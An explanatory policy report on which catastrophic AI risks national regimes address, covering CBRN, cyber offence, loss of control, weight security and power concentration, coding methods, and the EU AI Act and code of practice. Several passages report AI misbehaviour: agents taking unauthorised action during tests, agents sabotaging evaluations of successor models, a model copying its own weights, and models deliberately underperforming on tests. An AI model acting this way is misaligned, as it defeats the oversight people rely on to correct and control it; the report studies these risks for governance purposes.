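# Which catastrophic AI risks national regimes address

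## Five risk types and the tools states use

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) through laws, codes, executive orders and public bodies, which together form a jurisdiction's AI regime. Much of this regulation addresses harms that are already common, such as discrimination by automated systems and fraud with cloned voices. A smaller part addresses catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of mass death, very large economic damage or a lasting loss of human or democratic control. Laws and researchers each set their own thresholds for what counts as catastrophic. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, gives the examples of several million deaths and severe disruption of the global social and political order.

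Five catastrophic AI risks matter for a comparison of national regimes: biological and chemical misuse, cyber offence, loss of control over AI systems, theft of model weights, and power concentration. They arise mostly from frontier models, those at or near the highest current capability. A common claim is that national regimes address misuse and present harms but seldom misalignment. Whether that is true depends partly on the terms used, because a legislature can regulate misuse, misalignment or loss of control without regulating the other two.

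### Biological and chemical misuse

Misuse is harm that a person intends and an AI system helps cause. Lawmakers usually group biological and chemical weapons with radiological and nuclear weapons under the term CBRN. CBRN uplift is the technical term for how much easier a model makes it to develop or use such a weapon than it would be without the model.

Chin traces one route to a biological attack, which begins when a developer releases a biological design tool, a model that can propose new proteins or other biological agents. A malicious actor uses the tool to design a pathogen, produces the pathogen in a laboratory and releases it. A general-purpose chatbot can help at other steps, for instance by explaining why a culture keeps failing. Chin found no credible claim that models had suggested new paths to a bioweapon, so the concern is that they could make known ones easier to follow. The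 anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people and infected 17 others, and investigators concluded that the perpetrator had sophisticated equipment and the skill to grow and dry purified spores. A model might give some of that skill to someone who lacks it.

It is uncertain how much AI would help someone build a biological weapon. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, cites a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. It also cites a study in which models without safeguards gave substantial help compared with internet access alone, though earlier studies found small effects or none. Researchers mostly run such studies on harmless stand-in tasks, since the real experiment could breach weapons treaties.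 The results are therefore better evidence of what models know than of how many people could now build a weapon. Specialised tools are a separate worry, as a survey of 375 biological AI tools found that only 3% had any safeguards.

### Cyber offence

Cyber offence is the use of a model to attack computer systems, either by people or by the model acting alone. For example, an attacker could direct an AI agent, a system that can act with little supervision, at the company that runs a national electricity grid. The agent would scan the company's network, find an unpatched flaw, write code to exploit it and keep hidden access until the attacker chose to cut the power. Chin draws a parallel with Stuxnet, a computer worm that reportedly put about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges out of service, which shows that code alone can do physical damage.

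Models can already do a good deal of this work. In a competition run by the American defence research agency DARPA, one AI system found 77% of the flaws the organisers had planted in real software, and in November 2025 a developer reported that an intruder had used its models to automate 80–90% of an operation. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence ends in December 2025, knew of no real attack that AI had carried out from start to finish. That finding became less reassuring in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and two frontier developers each published accounts of agents that took unauthorised action against real systems and people during capability tests. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of places that host no frontier developer, reports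 that the institute counted nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs.

Nobody had ordered those actions, so "misuse" is a poor description. They are borderline cases between cyber offence and loss of control, and a regime that defines cyber offence by a human attacker's intent would leave them out.

### Loss of control and misalignment

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably correct, interrupt or shut down an AI system. One possible cause is misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend.

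*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes how a company could lose control of its AI systems through a "misalignment cycle". The company hands its AI research over to AI agents, some of which are misaligned and good at hiding it. These agents sabotage the tests on the next model, so the company misses that model's misalignment and uses it for further research. Each misaligned successor is more capable than the last, until the people in charge can no longer tell what their systems are doing or stop them. The cycle is still a projection, although the paper notes that misaligned agents have already tried to hack government websites and outside companies.

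Misalignment often occurs without any loss of control. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned the wrong goal, but nobody was in danger. In another experiment, human feedback made models better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at being correct, because training rewarded an imperfect proxy for what the researchers wanted.

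People can also lose control without misalignment. A user might instruct a capable model to evade oversight, and the model would then be doing what the user intends. Chin describes a slower path in which AI displaces human labour across the economy and people lose their autonomy, even if no single system resists human control. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They argue that people can lose it through disruption by AI even if no AI gains control of anything.

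That definition is much wider than most regulators would need, but even the narrower ones differ. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* counts a temporary loss of control, while Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The test incidents of July 2026 arguably meet the first standard but not the second, since the testers could evidently still investigate them and write them up.

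The distinction between misalignment as a cause and loss of control as an outcome affects how lawmakers write duties. A duty to assess the risk of loss of control applies whatever the cause, so the statute need not mention a model's aims. A duty to test models for deceptive behaviour would bear on misalignment even if the developer could still switch the model off. Searching legal texts for the word "misalignment" will therefore understate how far regimes deal with the problem, while searching for "loss of control" may overstate it.

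### Weight security

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Weight security means protecting the weights from theft, leakage or tampering. In the simplest case, intruders break into a developer's network, copy the weights of its best model, run the copy on their own hardware and use it to plan an attack.

Stealing a model's weights doesn't itself kill anyone, unlike a pathogen release or a grid failure, but it undermines every other protection. Developers screen requests, filter answers and block suspicious accounts on their own servers, so none of these measures apply to a stolen copy. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests does change the weights themselves, but a thief with some skill can reverse that training. Bengio and colleagues make the same observation about open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights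 deliberately. Nobody can recall these models, and users can run them unmonitored. A thief, however, can take a model that its developer judged too dangerous to publish.

Weight security also matters for loss of control, because a model that copied its own weights to an outside computer could keep running after a shutdown. In at least one laboratory study, a model given the opportunity copied what it treated as its own weights to new servers. Models still failed at other steps they would need to keep running on their own, such as passing cloud providers' identity checks.

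### Power concentration

Power concentration is the use of AI by a small group, in a state or a company, to gain or keep power without the usual checks. An insider at a developer could tamper with a model by training it to pursue a hidden objective. If ministries and armed forces then adopted the model, it could covertly favour the insider's faction in a later constitutional crisis. Researchers have trained models to pursue simple hidden objectives, but Bengio and colleagues say that nobody has established whether tampering is feasible in practice, and some experts expect ordinary security measures to prevent it. A government could also entrench itself without tampering, by using AI to surveil its opponents.

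Market concentration means that a few companies hold most of the customers, computing power or revenue. Competition authorities have long experience with it, but it differs from the seizure of power. A company can dominate its market without seeking political power, and a ruler can buy the tools of repression even when many companies compete to sell them. A merger rule for AI companies is therefore poor evidence that a regime addresses the seizure of power. Researchers disagree about how likely such a seizure is.

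Remedies for concentration of power can also work against the other aims. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that encouraging open-weight models could spread power but make it harder to limit what attackers can do.

### Present harms

Present harms are those already common in deployed AI, such as discrimination, deepfakes, fraud and breaches of privacy. Curl and Rozenshtein sort AI harms into six groups: misinformation, biased decisions, loss of privacy, economic harm, security threats and psychological harm. CBRN weapons and cyberattacks fall under security threats, most of the other harms are present harms, and loss of control has no separate group. American state legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150. The press calls all these bills "AI legislation", whether they concern biased hiring tools or frontier models.

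Present harms have identifiable victims, and people count the incidents. Schwab and colleagues cite the AI Incident Database, which recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, though they caution that such monitors give only a partial picture. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which draws on incident records up to August 2026, finds strong evidence of fraud and cyberattacks. The evidence for catastrophic risks is mainly laboratory tests, threat models and the occasional alarming incident, and legislators who waited for a record of past disasters would act too late.

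Cyber offence includes both present harms and potential catastrophes. Ransomware in one clinic is a present harm, but the same technique used against a country's hospitals all at once could be a catastrophe. An ordinary law against hacking covers both, even though it wasn't written for catastrophes.

### The tools

States have six main tools, which differ in whom they can apply to and when they take effect. A developer trains a model, a deployer builds it into a product or service, and a user gives it tasks.

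| Tool | Whom it can reach | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Developers, deployers, users and the state itself | Before or after release |
| Code of practice | Mainly developers and deployers that sign | Mostly before release, with some continuing duties |
| AI institute | Developers, usually with their consent | Before or after release |
| Export control | Sellers of chips and other controlled technology; developers, where it covers weights | Often before training begins |
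| Procurement rule | The state's own agencies and their suppliers | Before the state buys or uses a system |
| Criminal law | Mainly users; developers and officials in some cases | Usually after the act |

A statute is the most flexible of these tools because it can create duties for almost anyone. California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act, for example, require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents or face civil penalties. Some statutes use a training-compute threshold to determine which developers they cover. The threshold is a number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which Senate Bill 53 sets at 10²⁶. Regulators can estimate a model's training compute before anyone tests it, but compute is only a proxy for danger because developers now get much of their improvement from techniques they apply after initial training.

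A code of practice sets out good conduct in more detail than a statute can. The European Union's code for general-purpose AI asks developers of the most advanced models to adopt and update a safety framework. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, these developers must always assess four risks: CBRN threats, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The code is voluntary, but its drafting chairs describe it as a way to comply with binding obligations under the EU's AI Act, in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. Those obligations give developers much more reason to sign than they would have if no statute backed the code.

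AI institutes test advanced models or research their risks. They can find dangerous capabilities that no legislator foresaw, but the developer often decides what happens next. Schwab and colleagues surveyed twenty jurisdictions and found that almost no evaluation body had the power to act on its findings. A risk can therefore appear in guidance, or be tested by a public body, long before any developer has a binding duty to reduce it.

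Export controls require a licence to send listed goods or technology abroad. Controls on AI chips can slow a foreign developer's training, but they don't regulate how a domestic developer trains or tests its models. Procurement rules set conditions on what the state buys. They are among the few tools that routinely constrain the government's own use of AI, which makes them relevant to power concentration. For example, a defence ministry could refuse any model that had not passed a check for hidden objectives.

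Criminal law punishes people who release pathogens or break into computers, with or without AI. It suits misuse, which has a culprit, better than loss of control, which it fits badly because no one may have intended the harm. Looking at prohibitions more broadly, Schwab and colleagues found that they address what an actor does with a system nearly four times as often as what a system can do, so enforcement has to wait for harm. Curl and Rozenshtein note that prevention is more valuable when harm is hard to reverse, but that it requires lawmakers to predict the harm and risks forbidding too much.

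A rule that takes effect only when a developer puts a model on the market comes too late for weight theft and the misalignment cycle. A thief can steal weights before the model is released, and the misalignment cycle takes place inside the company, among systems that may never go on sale.

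## Deciding whether a regime covers a risk

A claim that a country "covers" loss of control may rest on one sentence in a strategy paper, or on a duty that a regulator can enforce with fines. Researchers who compare regimes label each legal text with codes that record what it does about each risk. Careful readers can assign different codes to the same text, because coding involves several choices that the text doesn't settle.

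### What a coder has to decide

California's Senate Bill 53 illustrates most of these choices. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) is a copy of the statute in a public archive of AI law.

A text may name a risk or only imply it. The definitions in Senate Bill 53 list as a critical safety incident a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This is misaligned behaviour, but a search for "misalignment" would miss it because the definitions never use the word. However, a coder who accepted every implied reference might count any law that mentions human oversight as covering misalignment.

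Where a statute mentions a risk also matters. Many statutes open with a preamble or list of findings that explains why the legislature acted but imposes no duties. The findings in California's act mention AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. The act's operative clauses, which have legal effect, define catastrophic risk to include more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". They also require large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish for such risks.

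Documents that aren't legally binding can still use mandatory language. Schwab and colleagues surveyed twenty jurisdictions, coding wording and legal force separately, and found 94 provisions phrased as requirements, most of them outside binding law. Guidance can also have more force than its wording suggests. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", which nobody could learn from the text alone.

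A binding duty may also fall on someone other than the developer. For example, a 2025 Brazilian judicial resolution binds the courts when they adopt AI but places no duty on the company that trained the model.

Finally, a duty may apply before or after release. Senate Bill 53 contains both kinds. Large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments by the time they deploy a new frontier model, and developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. A coder who recorded only the second duty would wrongly classify the act as one that applies only after harm occurs.

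### How Schwab and colleagues mapped twenty jurisdictions

Schwab and colleagues turned these choices into written rules. Five researchers divided up the jurisdictions and worked from 8 June to 30 July 2026. They started from the OECD and UNESCO inventories, then read official gazettes, statute databases and regulators' guidance, using the same search terms everywhere. They did not accept summaries or news reports as sources.

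An eight-step scope test then determined which documents to include. The study covered general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks. A document could qualify mainly by defining general-purpose AI or a recognised sub-class such as generative AI, or by containing provisions that address a risk specific to such models. It did not qualify merely by using the phrase "generative AI" without defining it or by citing recent advances as background. The Council of Europe's AI convention, the only binding international treaty on AI, failed the test because its definition and duties concern AI systems in general.

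Under a special rule, a provision on loss of control or CBRN uplift could bring a document into the study even if the rest of the document dealt with AI in general. The researchers call these two risks "brightlines" because they consider them inherent to advanced general-purpose models and absent from narrow ones. They looked for brightline provisions before applying the general test, because that test tended to exclude a document before anyone had reached the relevant clause. Their fairly broad definition of loss of control includes systems that circumvent human oversight and systems that recursively improve themselves.

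The special rule makes comparisons between risks harder. It did not apply to clauses on cyber offence, weight theft or power concentration in general AI laws, so the researchers are more likely to have missed them. They still found fewer risk-assessment provisions on loss of control (11) than on cyber risk (21). The low count for loss of control is more convincing because the method favoured finding such provisions.

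In each document, the researchers looked for four kinds of provision: duties to assess large-scale risks, duties to evaluate models or verify claims about them, prohibitions and the monitoring that supports them, and duties to report serious incidents. A duty only to guard model weights would apparently fit none of these. The researchers copied the wording of each provision and normally made one record per section. A section that required a test and banned a use would usually produce one record with two labels, while a duty spread over three sections could produce three records. The 382 provisions therefore show where regimes have written the most rules, but not where the rules are strictest.

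The researchers also recorded a "confirmed absence" when a completed search turned up no provision of a given kind and an outside expert knew of no further document. If they could not complete the search, or doubted the result, they marked coverage as uncertain. In South Africa they found no qualifying document, and the only candidate was a draft policy that the government withdrew in April 2026. An ordinary policy tracker would leave that row blank, so readers could not tell whether South Africa had no rules or nobody had looked. A confirmed absence means only that a defined search found nothing, and a relevant provision could still exist elsewhere in the country's law.

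Several limits affect how far the results can go:

- **Date.** The map is a snapshot of 30 July 2026, and the researchers expect it to go out of date within months.
- **AI assistance and translation.** An AI model helped extract provisions from much of the material. Nobody on the team read Arabic, German, Hebrew or Korean well, so they relied on AI translation with checks. An error in Korean would matter more than most, because South Korea is one of the few places in the study with binding duties on developers.
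- **European concepts.** The researchers built their categories partly from the EU's AI Act, and they acknowledge that this helps explain why the EU appears to have the most complete regime. They set a lower threshold for systemic risk than the EU does, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.
- **Choice of places.** The study leaves out the United States and China, where developers build most of the most capable models.

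The researchers reran the analysis without the twelve documents that had qualified only because they defined generative AI. This check supported the main results, and the pattern of few binding duties on developers became slightly clearer.

The exclusion of defence and national-security documents is probably the most serious limitation for catastrophic risks, because it means the results describe only civilian AI rules. States often exempt military systems from their AI laws and govern them through unpublished rules, so the researchers could not have distinguished a secret rule from no rule. They found one prohibition on CBRN uplift and none on offensive cyber capability, but acknowledge that defence and national-security rules may include some such provisions.

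### Archives and machine coding

AGORA, the archive that holds the copy of Senate Bill 53, covers the United States much more thoroughly. *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)* (Arnold, Schiff and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers at CSET and Purdue University compile and code it. One person decides whether a document deals with AI directly enough to include. An annotator then reads it in full and applies the relevant codes from a set of 77, which cover risk factors, harms, governance strategies, incentives and fields of use. A second annotator reviews the result and discusses any disagreement. Annotators may consider only the operative text, so California's findings on loss of control would not justify a code by themselves.

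Two separate pairs of annotators coded the same 21 documents to measure agreement. They scored 0.83 overall on Gwet's AC1, a statistic that corrects for chance and equals 1 when coders agree perfectly. Scores for individual codes ranged from 0.43 to 1, so annotators can often disagree on a code even when the average is good. The sample is also small.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative used the same archive but replaced the annotators with a language model. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025) rated more than 950 documents against MIT's list of 24 risks. According to CSET, which took part, the team first compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents, then chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the rest. Six documents are too few to show how well a model handles the many kinds of text in the archive, and the initiative described a systematic validation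 as still under way in its edition based on a March 2026 snapshot.

Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, used these ratings for 684 federal documents dating from January 2020 to January 2026. A document received a score of 1 if it did not mention a risk, 2 for a brief mention, and 3 if it set out measures in detail, typically in at least a paragraph. The categories closest to the catastrophic risks gave these results:

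| MIT risk category | Documents that mention it | Documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 |
| Power centralisation and unfair distribution of benefits | 21 | 1 |

Federal documents mention cyberattacks and weapons about three times as often as misaligned goals, which fits the common claim that regimes address misuse but seldom misalignment. But the categories match the five catastrophic risks only roughly. One category combines cyber offence with every kind of weapon, and "security weaknesses" covers any attack on an AI system, not only the theft of weights. Loss of control has no category of its own, and the nearest one, "loss of human agency and autonomy", is mostly about people handing decisions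 to AI. The documents also include bills, and each document counts once, so a narrow bill counts as much as a major executive order.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that the model also made mistakes, tending to count documents as covering a risk when they merely used the language of governance. If that bias affects every category, the true numbers are lower than those in the table. The Initiative's *AI Governance Map* warns that the model applied one category, "governance failure", too inaccurately for anyone to conclude that documents often cover it. Hung and colleagues nevertheless list governance failure among the four risks that federal documents mention most.

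Human experts also disagree about legal texts. *AIReg-Bench* (2025) tests how well language models judge compliance with the EU's AI Act. For this test, legal experts attended a training session on the act and then scored excerpts from 1 to 5 for probable compliance. They agreed only moderately. In the worst case, about credit scoring, one expert gave a 1 and two gave a 5. Judging compliance is harder than checking whether a law mentions a risk, but deciding whether a law *implies* a risk calls for similar judgement.

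### A scale of coverage

These projects mostly measure how much a document discusses a risk. To compare regimes, we also need to measure whether anyone has to act on the risk. The coverage scale below was devised for that purpose and has no official standing.

| Level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The regime does not name the risk |
| 1 | Soft law names the risk |
| 2 | A public body tests for or monitors the risk but has no power over developers |
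| 3 | Developers have a binding duty that covers the risk |

For each risk, a regime gets the highest level that any of its laws or public bodies reaches. A preamble can score at most 1 because it creates no duty. A bill does not count until a legislature passes it, but an enacted law counts even if it has not yet taken effect. A binding duty that falls only on users or deployers cannot score a 3.

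The levels are ranks, so averaging them would be misleading. A law that only requires developers to publish a safety plan reaches level 3, as does one that forbids them to release a dangerous model, so a 3 does not mean that a duty is demanding. A level 2 institute with skilled staff might find more dangers than would come to light under either law.

The same numbers mean different things on other scales. *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (Franklin, 2026) scored 21 instruments from 0 to 3 on each of 29 risks, reserving 3 for texts with both provisions and enforcement mechanisms. The average score was 0.64. A detailed bill that never passed could receive a 3 on the MIT scale but would not count here.

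### Four ways of writing about loss of control

Schwab and colleagues found four texts that describe loss of control differently and share no threshold or trigger. The levels below come from applying the coverage scale to their account of each text.

| Text | How it addresses loss of control | Legal force | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emirati AI ethics guidance | AI must not autonomously hurt or deceive people | Advisory | 1 |
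| New South Wales AI Assessment Framework, 2026 | Limits on self-replication and real-time kill switches | Mandatory for state agencies | 2 |
| India's AI Governance Guidelines, 2025 | Human approval for critical actions by autonomous systems | Advisory | 1 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, 2025 | A developer must not proceed if the risk is unacceptable | Voluntary code linked to binding duties on developers | 3, with the AI Act |

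The Emirati wording is the most absolute of the four, but it has little legal force. It is also debatable whether it concerns loss of control, because a chatbot that deceived a customer would violate the principle even if its operator could switch it off at once. A strict coder would score the wording 0, and the score of 1 depends on accepting Schwab and colleagues' reading.

India's guidelines are a similar case, because human approval is a way of keeping control but would also catch ordinary errors. The approval requirement is close enough to the risk of losing control to score 1. It can't score higher because the guidelines are advisory.

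The New South Wales framework is much more concrete. State agencies have to consider whether a system can be shut down without resistance, and whether it shows deception, collusion or self-preservation. Because public bodies check for the risk, the framework is at level 2. It is a borderline case because agencies examine only the systems they use, so a developer that sells nothing to the state can ignore the framework. The level applies to New South Wales, not to Australia as a whole.

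The EU's AI Act and voluntary code together reach level 3 for loss of control. The Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to carry out adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model fail or misbehave, and the code lists loss of control as a systemic risk. The code alone would score only 1. A developer that refused to sign it would still be legally required to do the testing, but could dispute what the Act requires for loss of control in particular.

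### What general law already covers

Counts of AI-specific rules leave out much of the law that applies to misuse. Arnold and colleagues exclude from AGORA most laws that predate modern machine learning, even those broad enough to apply to AI. AGORA omits the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, for example, though it would include guidance applying the Act to discriminatory algorithms. The same rule excludes older statutes on weapons and hacking. Schwab and colleagues include a technology-neutral law only if it targets a harm specific to general-purpose AI and expressly covers AI-generated material or conduct. An ordinary hacking statute would not qualify.

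Yet those older statutes apply whether or not the offender used AI, so a 0 for biological or cyber misuse does not mean that the misuse is legal. A comparison of regimes should note the general law beside the score. Hung and colleagues likewise warn that a low count in their own results does not show that a risk is unregulated.

General law helps less with loss of control than with misuse, because there may be no culprit to prosecute. Ordinary liability law might still reach a negligent developer, but usually only after someone has been harmed. Counts of AI-specific rules therefore understate coverage of misuse more than coverage of loss of control, so the gap between the two is probably wider than it appears from the counts.

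Whether a regime covers a risk depends on what "coverage" should mean. A hacking statute punishes the attacker, but it doesn't require a developer to find out whether its model could help one. It may also not apply when a model acts by itself. Senate Bill 53 partly addresses this gap by borrowing from criminal law. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that, without meaningful human oversight, does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it.

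## The European Union

The European Union's main AI law is the AI Act, a 2024 regulation. Most of it concerns particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, with stricter rules for uses that could do more harm to people's safety or rights. A much shorter set of rules covers catastrophic risk and applies to companies that develop general-purpose models, called "providers" in the Act. A voluntary code of practice sets out these rules in more detail. The code explicitly names misalignment, which is some evidence against the claim that regimes seldom address it.

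### Which models the rules cover

The strictest rules apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The legal definition accompanying *Article 55* describes this as a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The impact may come from a model's reach or from foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition doesn't mention computation, but the Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's Senate Bill 53.

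This definition covers much more than catastrophe, since large-scale discrimination could meet it. It also leaves out one part of biological risk, because a biological design tool is not a general-purpose model and so its developer has none of these duties.

The experts who chaired the drafting of the code assumed that only about 5–15 companies would have systemic-risk duties, according to their statement on the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. But they cited estimates that hundreds of models could pass the compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations within a few years, and suggested raising it or adding measures of capability. The Act lets the Commission, the EU's executive, amend the threshold. If it doesn't, its AI Office, which supervises these models, will have to divide its staff between the most advanced models and a growing number well behind them.

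### What the Act requires

Article 55 requires providers of these models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Providers must also report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity, as the law firm Hogan Lovells sets out in *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024). The duty to assess risks applies to a model's development as well as its sale or use, so it can cover dangers that arise inside the company.

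The article doesn't list particular catastrophes, but *Recital 110* in the preamble lists risks that "international approaches" have identified. These include lower barriers to CBRN weapons, offensive cyber capabilities such as finding and exploiting software flaws, models that copy themselves or train other models, and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The list also includes bias, disinformation and loss of privacy. It omits concentration of power, although the recital does mention harm to democratic processes.

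The recital alone would put the EU at level 1. But the Act defines systemic risk so broadly that lawyers need the recital to work out what a provider must assess. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, a July 2025 announcement of the code carried by EOC, gives chemical and biological weapons and loss of control as examples of risks that the Act itself requires providers to assess and mitigate. On this reading, companies that refuse to sign the code would also have to assess and mitigate those risks.

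### The code's four risks

The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) contains ten commitments. Signatories must always assess four "specified" risks: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. CBRN risks include accidents as well as attacks, while cyber offence is limited to large, sophisticated attacks. Harmful manipulation means that a model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of high-stakes decision-makers.

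The drafting took nine months and several rounds, with comments from companies, civil society and independent experts. In their statement, the chairs mention difficult trade-offs and legal constraints but do not explain why the list contains these four risks. The chapter bases the four risks on five broad types of risk, such as risks to public health, and on the international approaches in Recital 110.

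The final code turns the recital's references to weapons and cyber capabilities into two separate specified risks. It puts alignment, self-replication and the training of other models in its description of loss of control. Harmful manipulation partly replaces disinformation, while discrimination and privacy appear only in a longer list of examples that signatories draw on when they look for further risks.

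That longer list includes "concentration of power", along with major accidents, economic security and democratic processes. The code doesn't define the phrase, which could refer to a political faction or to a dominant company. A signatory has to consider it and tell the AI Office how it identified its risks. But unlike with the four specified risks, it can conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind and take no further steps on it.

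For each specified risk, a signatory must define measurable tiers based on what its models can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. Suppose a developer suspects that its new model recognises tests and deliberately does badly on them. The code classes this behaviour as deception, and the developer must use testing methods that make the behaviour less likely to distort the results. The developer also writes scenarios in which control could fail, estimates their probability and severity, and normally brings in independent evaluators. It then compares the results with its tiers, leaving a safety margin. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before continuing the model's development, release or use.

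The AI Office normally receives a full report by the time the model goes on the market. But the company chooses the tiers and makes the first judgement of what is acceptable. Two signatories could therefore follow the same procedure and reach different conclusions about similar models.

Misalignment appears twice in the code. The definition of loss of control lists "misalignment with human intent or values" as a possible cause, along with deception, power-seeking and resistance to changes in a model's goals. A separate list of model propensities, or behavioural tendencies, also includes misalignment, along with lawlessness and collusion with other AI systems. Signatories must consider these tendencies as possible sources of risk, but they have no separate duty to make a model aligned. The code would allow a misaligned model if the developer could show that the resulting risks were acceptable.

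The incident-reporting deadlines also cover actions a model takes by itself. Signatories to the code have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes a model copying its own weights out of secure storage. They have two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Both periods start when the company learns that its model was involved.

### Security for weights

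Signatories must set a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers they intend to keep out. At a minimum, the goal must cover insiders and capable outside groups that don't work for a state. The code describes such a group as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals spending several months and up to €1 million on one operation. It does not expressly require protection against foreign intelligence services, which could spend far more. A company would have to include them only if they counted as "expected" attackers, which is hard to deny for the most capable models.

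To meet the goal, signatories keep a register of every device that stores model weights, encrypt the weights, restrict entry to data centres and check the backgrounds of staff with access. They can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. The code's definition of insider threats includes AI models, so signatories also have to isolate models from systems that the models could use to copy themselves or sabotage training.

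A model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little from stealing it. As open-weight models improve, though, the exemption will cover more capable models.

### What common benchmarks measure

The code requires tests that match the state of the art for each risk. Standard benchmarks, the public question sets that developers use to compare models, would not be enough. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) checked which of the code's capabilities and propensities were tested by each of the 194,955 questions in six of these benchmarks. Experts labelled 597 questions, and the researchers used the language model that agreed best with the experts to label the rest. They then grouped the results under the four specified risks.

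| Risk | Share of questions related to it | Questions that test the most relevant capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 88.2% | 642 on manipulation, persuasion or deception |
| CBRN | 1.7% | 17 on CBRN capabilities |
| Cyber offence | 0.8% | 31 on offensive cyber capabilities |
| Loss of control | 0.4% | None on evading oversight, self-replication or automating AI research |

The figure for manipulation is too high because the researchers counted questions on hallucination and social bias towards it. In the largest benchmark, they treated any wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination. The figure for loss of control is also too high. Nearly all of it comes from 813 questions labelled as testing misalignment, most of which are philosophy exam questions about ethical theories. Answering these correctly doesn't show that a model would accept being switched off.

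The result partly reflects the choice of benchmarks. Prandi and colleagues left out coding and mathematics benchmarks, as well as SecureBio, a biosecurity test that OpenAI and Anthropic both used. Developers also run private tests for dangerous capabilities, so companies may test for these risks more than the study suggests. Its findings still show that a regulator could learn very little about loss of control from the scores that companies usually advertise.

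### The code's legal standing

Under Article 55's second paragraph, a company that follows a European harmonised standard (a technical standard written at the Commission's request) has a presumption of conformity, meaning that regulators assume it complies with the duties the standard covers. The code creates no such presumption, and according to its opening page, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A company that follows neither must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

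The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have nonetheless judged the code adequate. Signatories get less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance another way, according to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. This is a fairly good offer for a developer that would have to assess the same risks anyway.

The *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, rewrote the AI Act's paragraph on monitoring codes of practice. The Commission must now assess whether a code covers the duties in Article 55, taking the utmost account of the Board's opinion, and publish its conclusion. The new paragraph does not let the Commission make the code binding on companies that haven't signed it.

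The Omnibus did not change Article 55. It postponed duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, and banned systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. It also made the AI Office the sole supervisor of most AI systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model, and gave the Office powers to inspect the companies involved. The Office will therefore usually supervise both a chatbot and its underlying model.

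### Signatories and enforcement

By September 2026 the Commission listed 21 signatories of the whole code, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta and the Chinese developer DeepSeek were not on the list. Both would still have to comply with Article 55 for any model with systemic risk that they put on the EU market.

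The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to evaluate models and restrict access to them, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Enforcement starts in 2027 for models already on the market when the duties began, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

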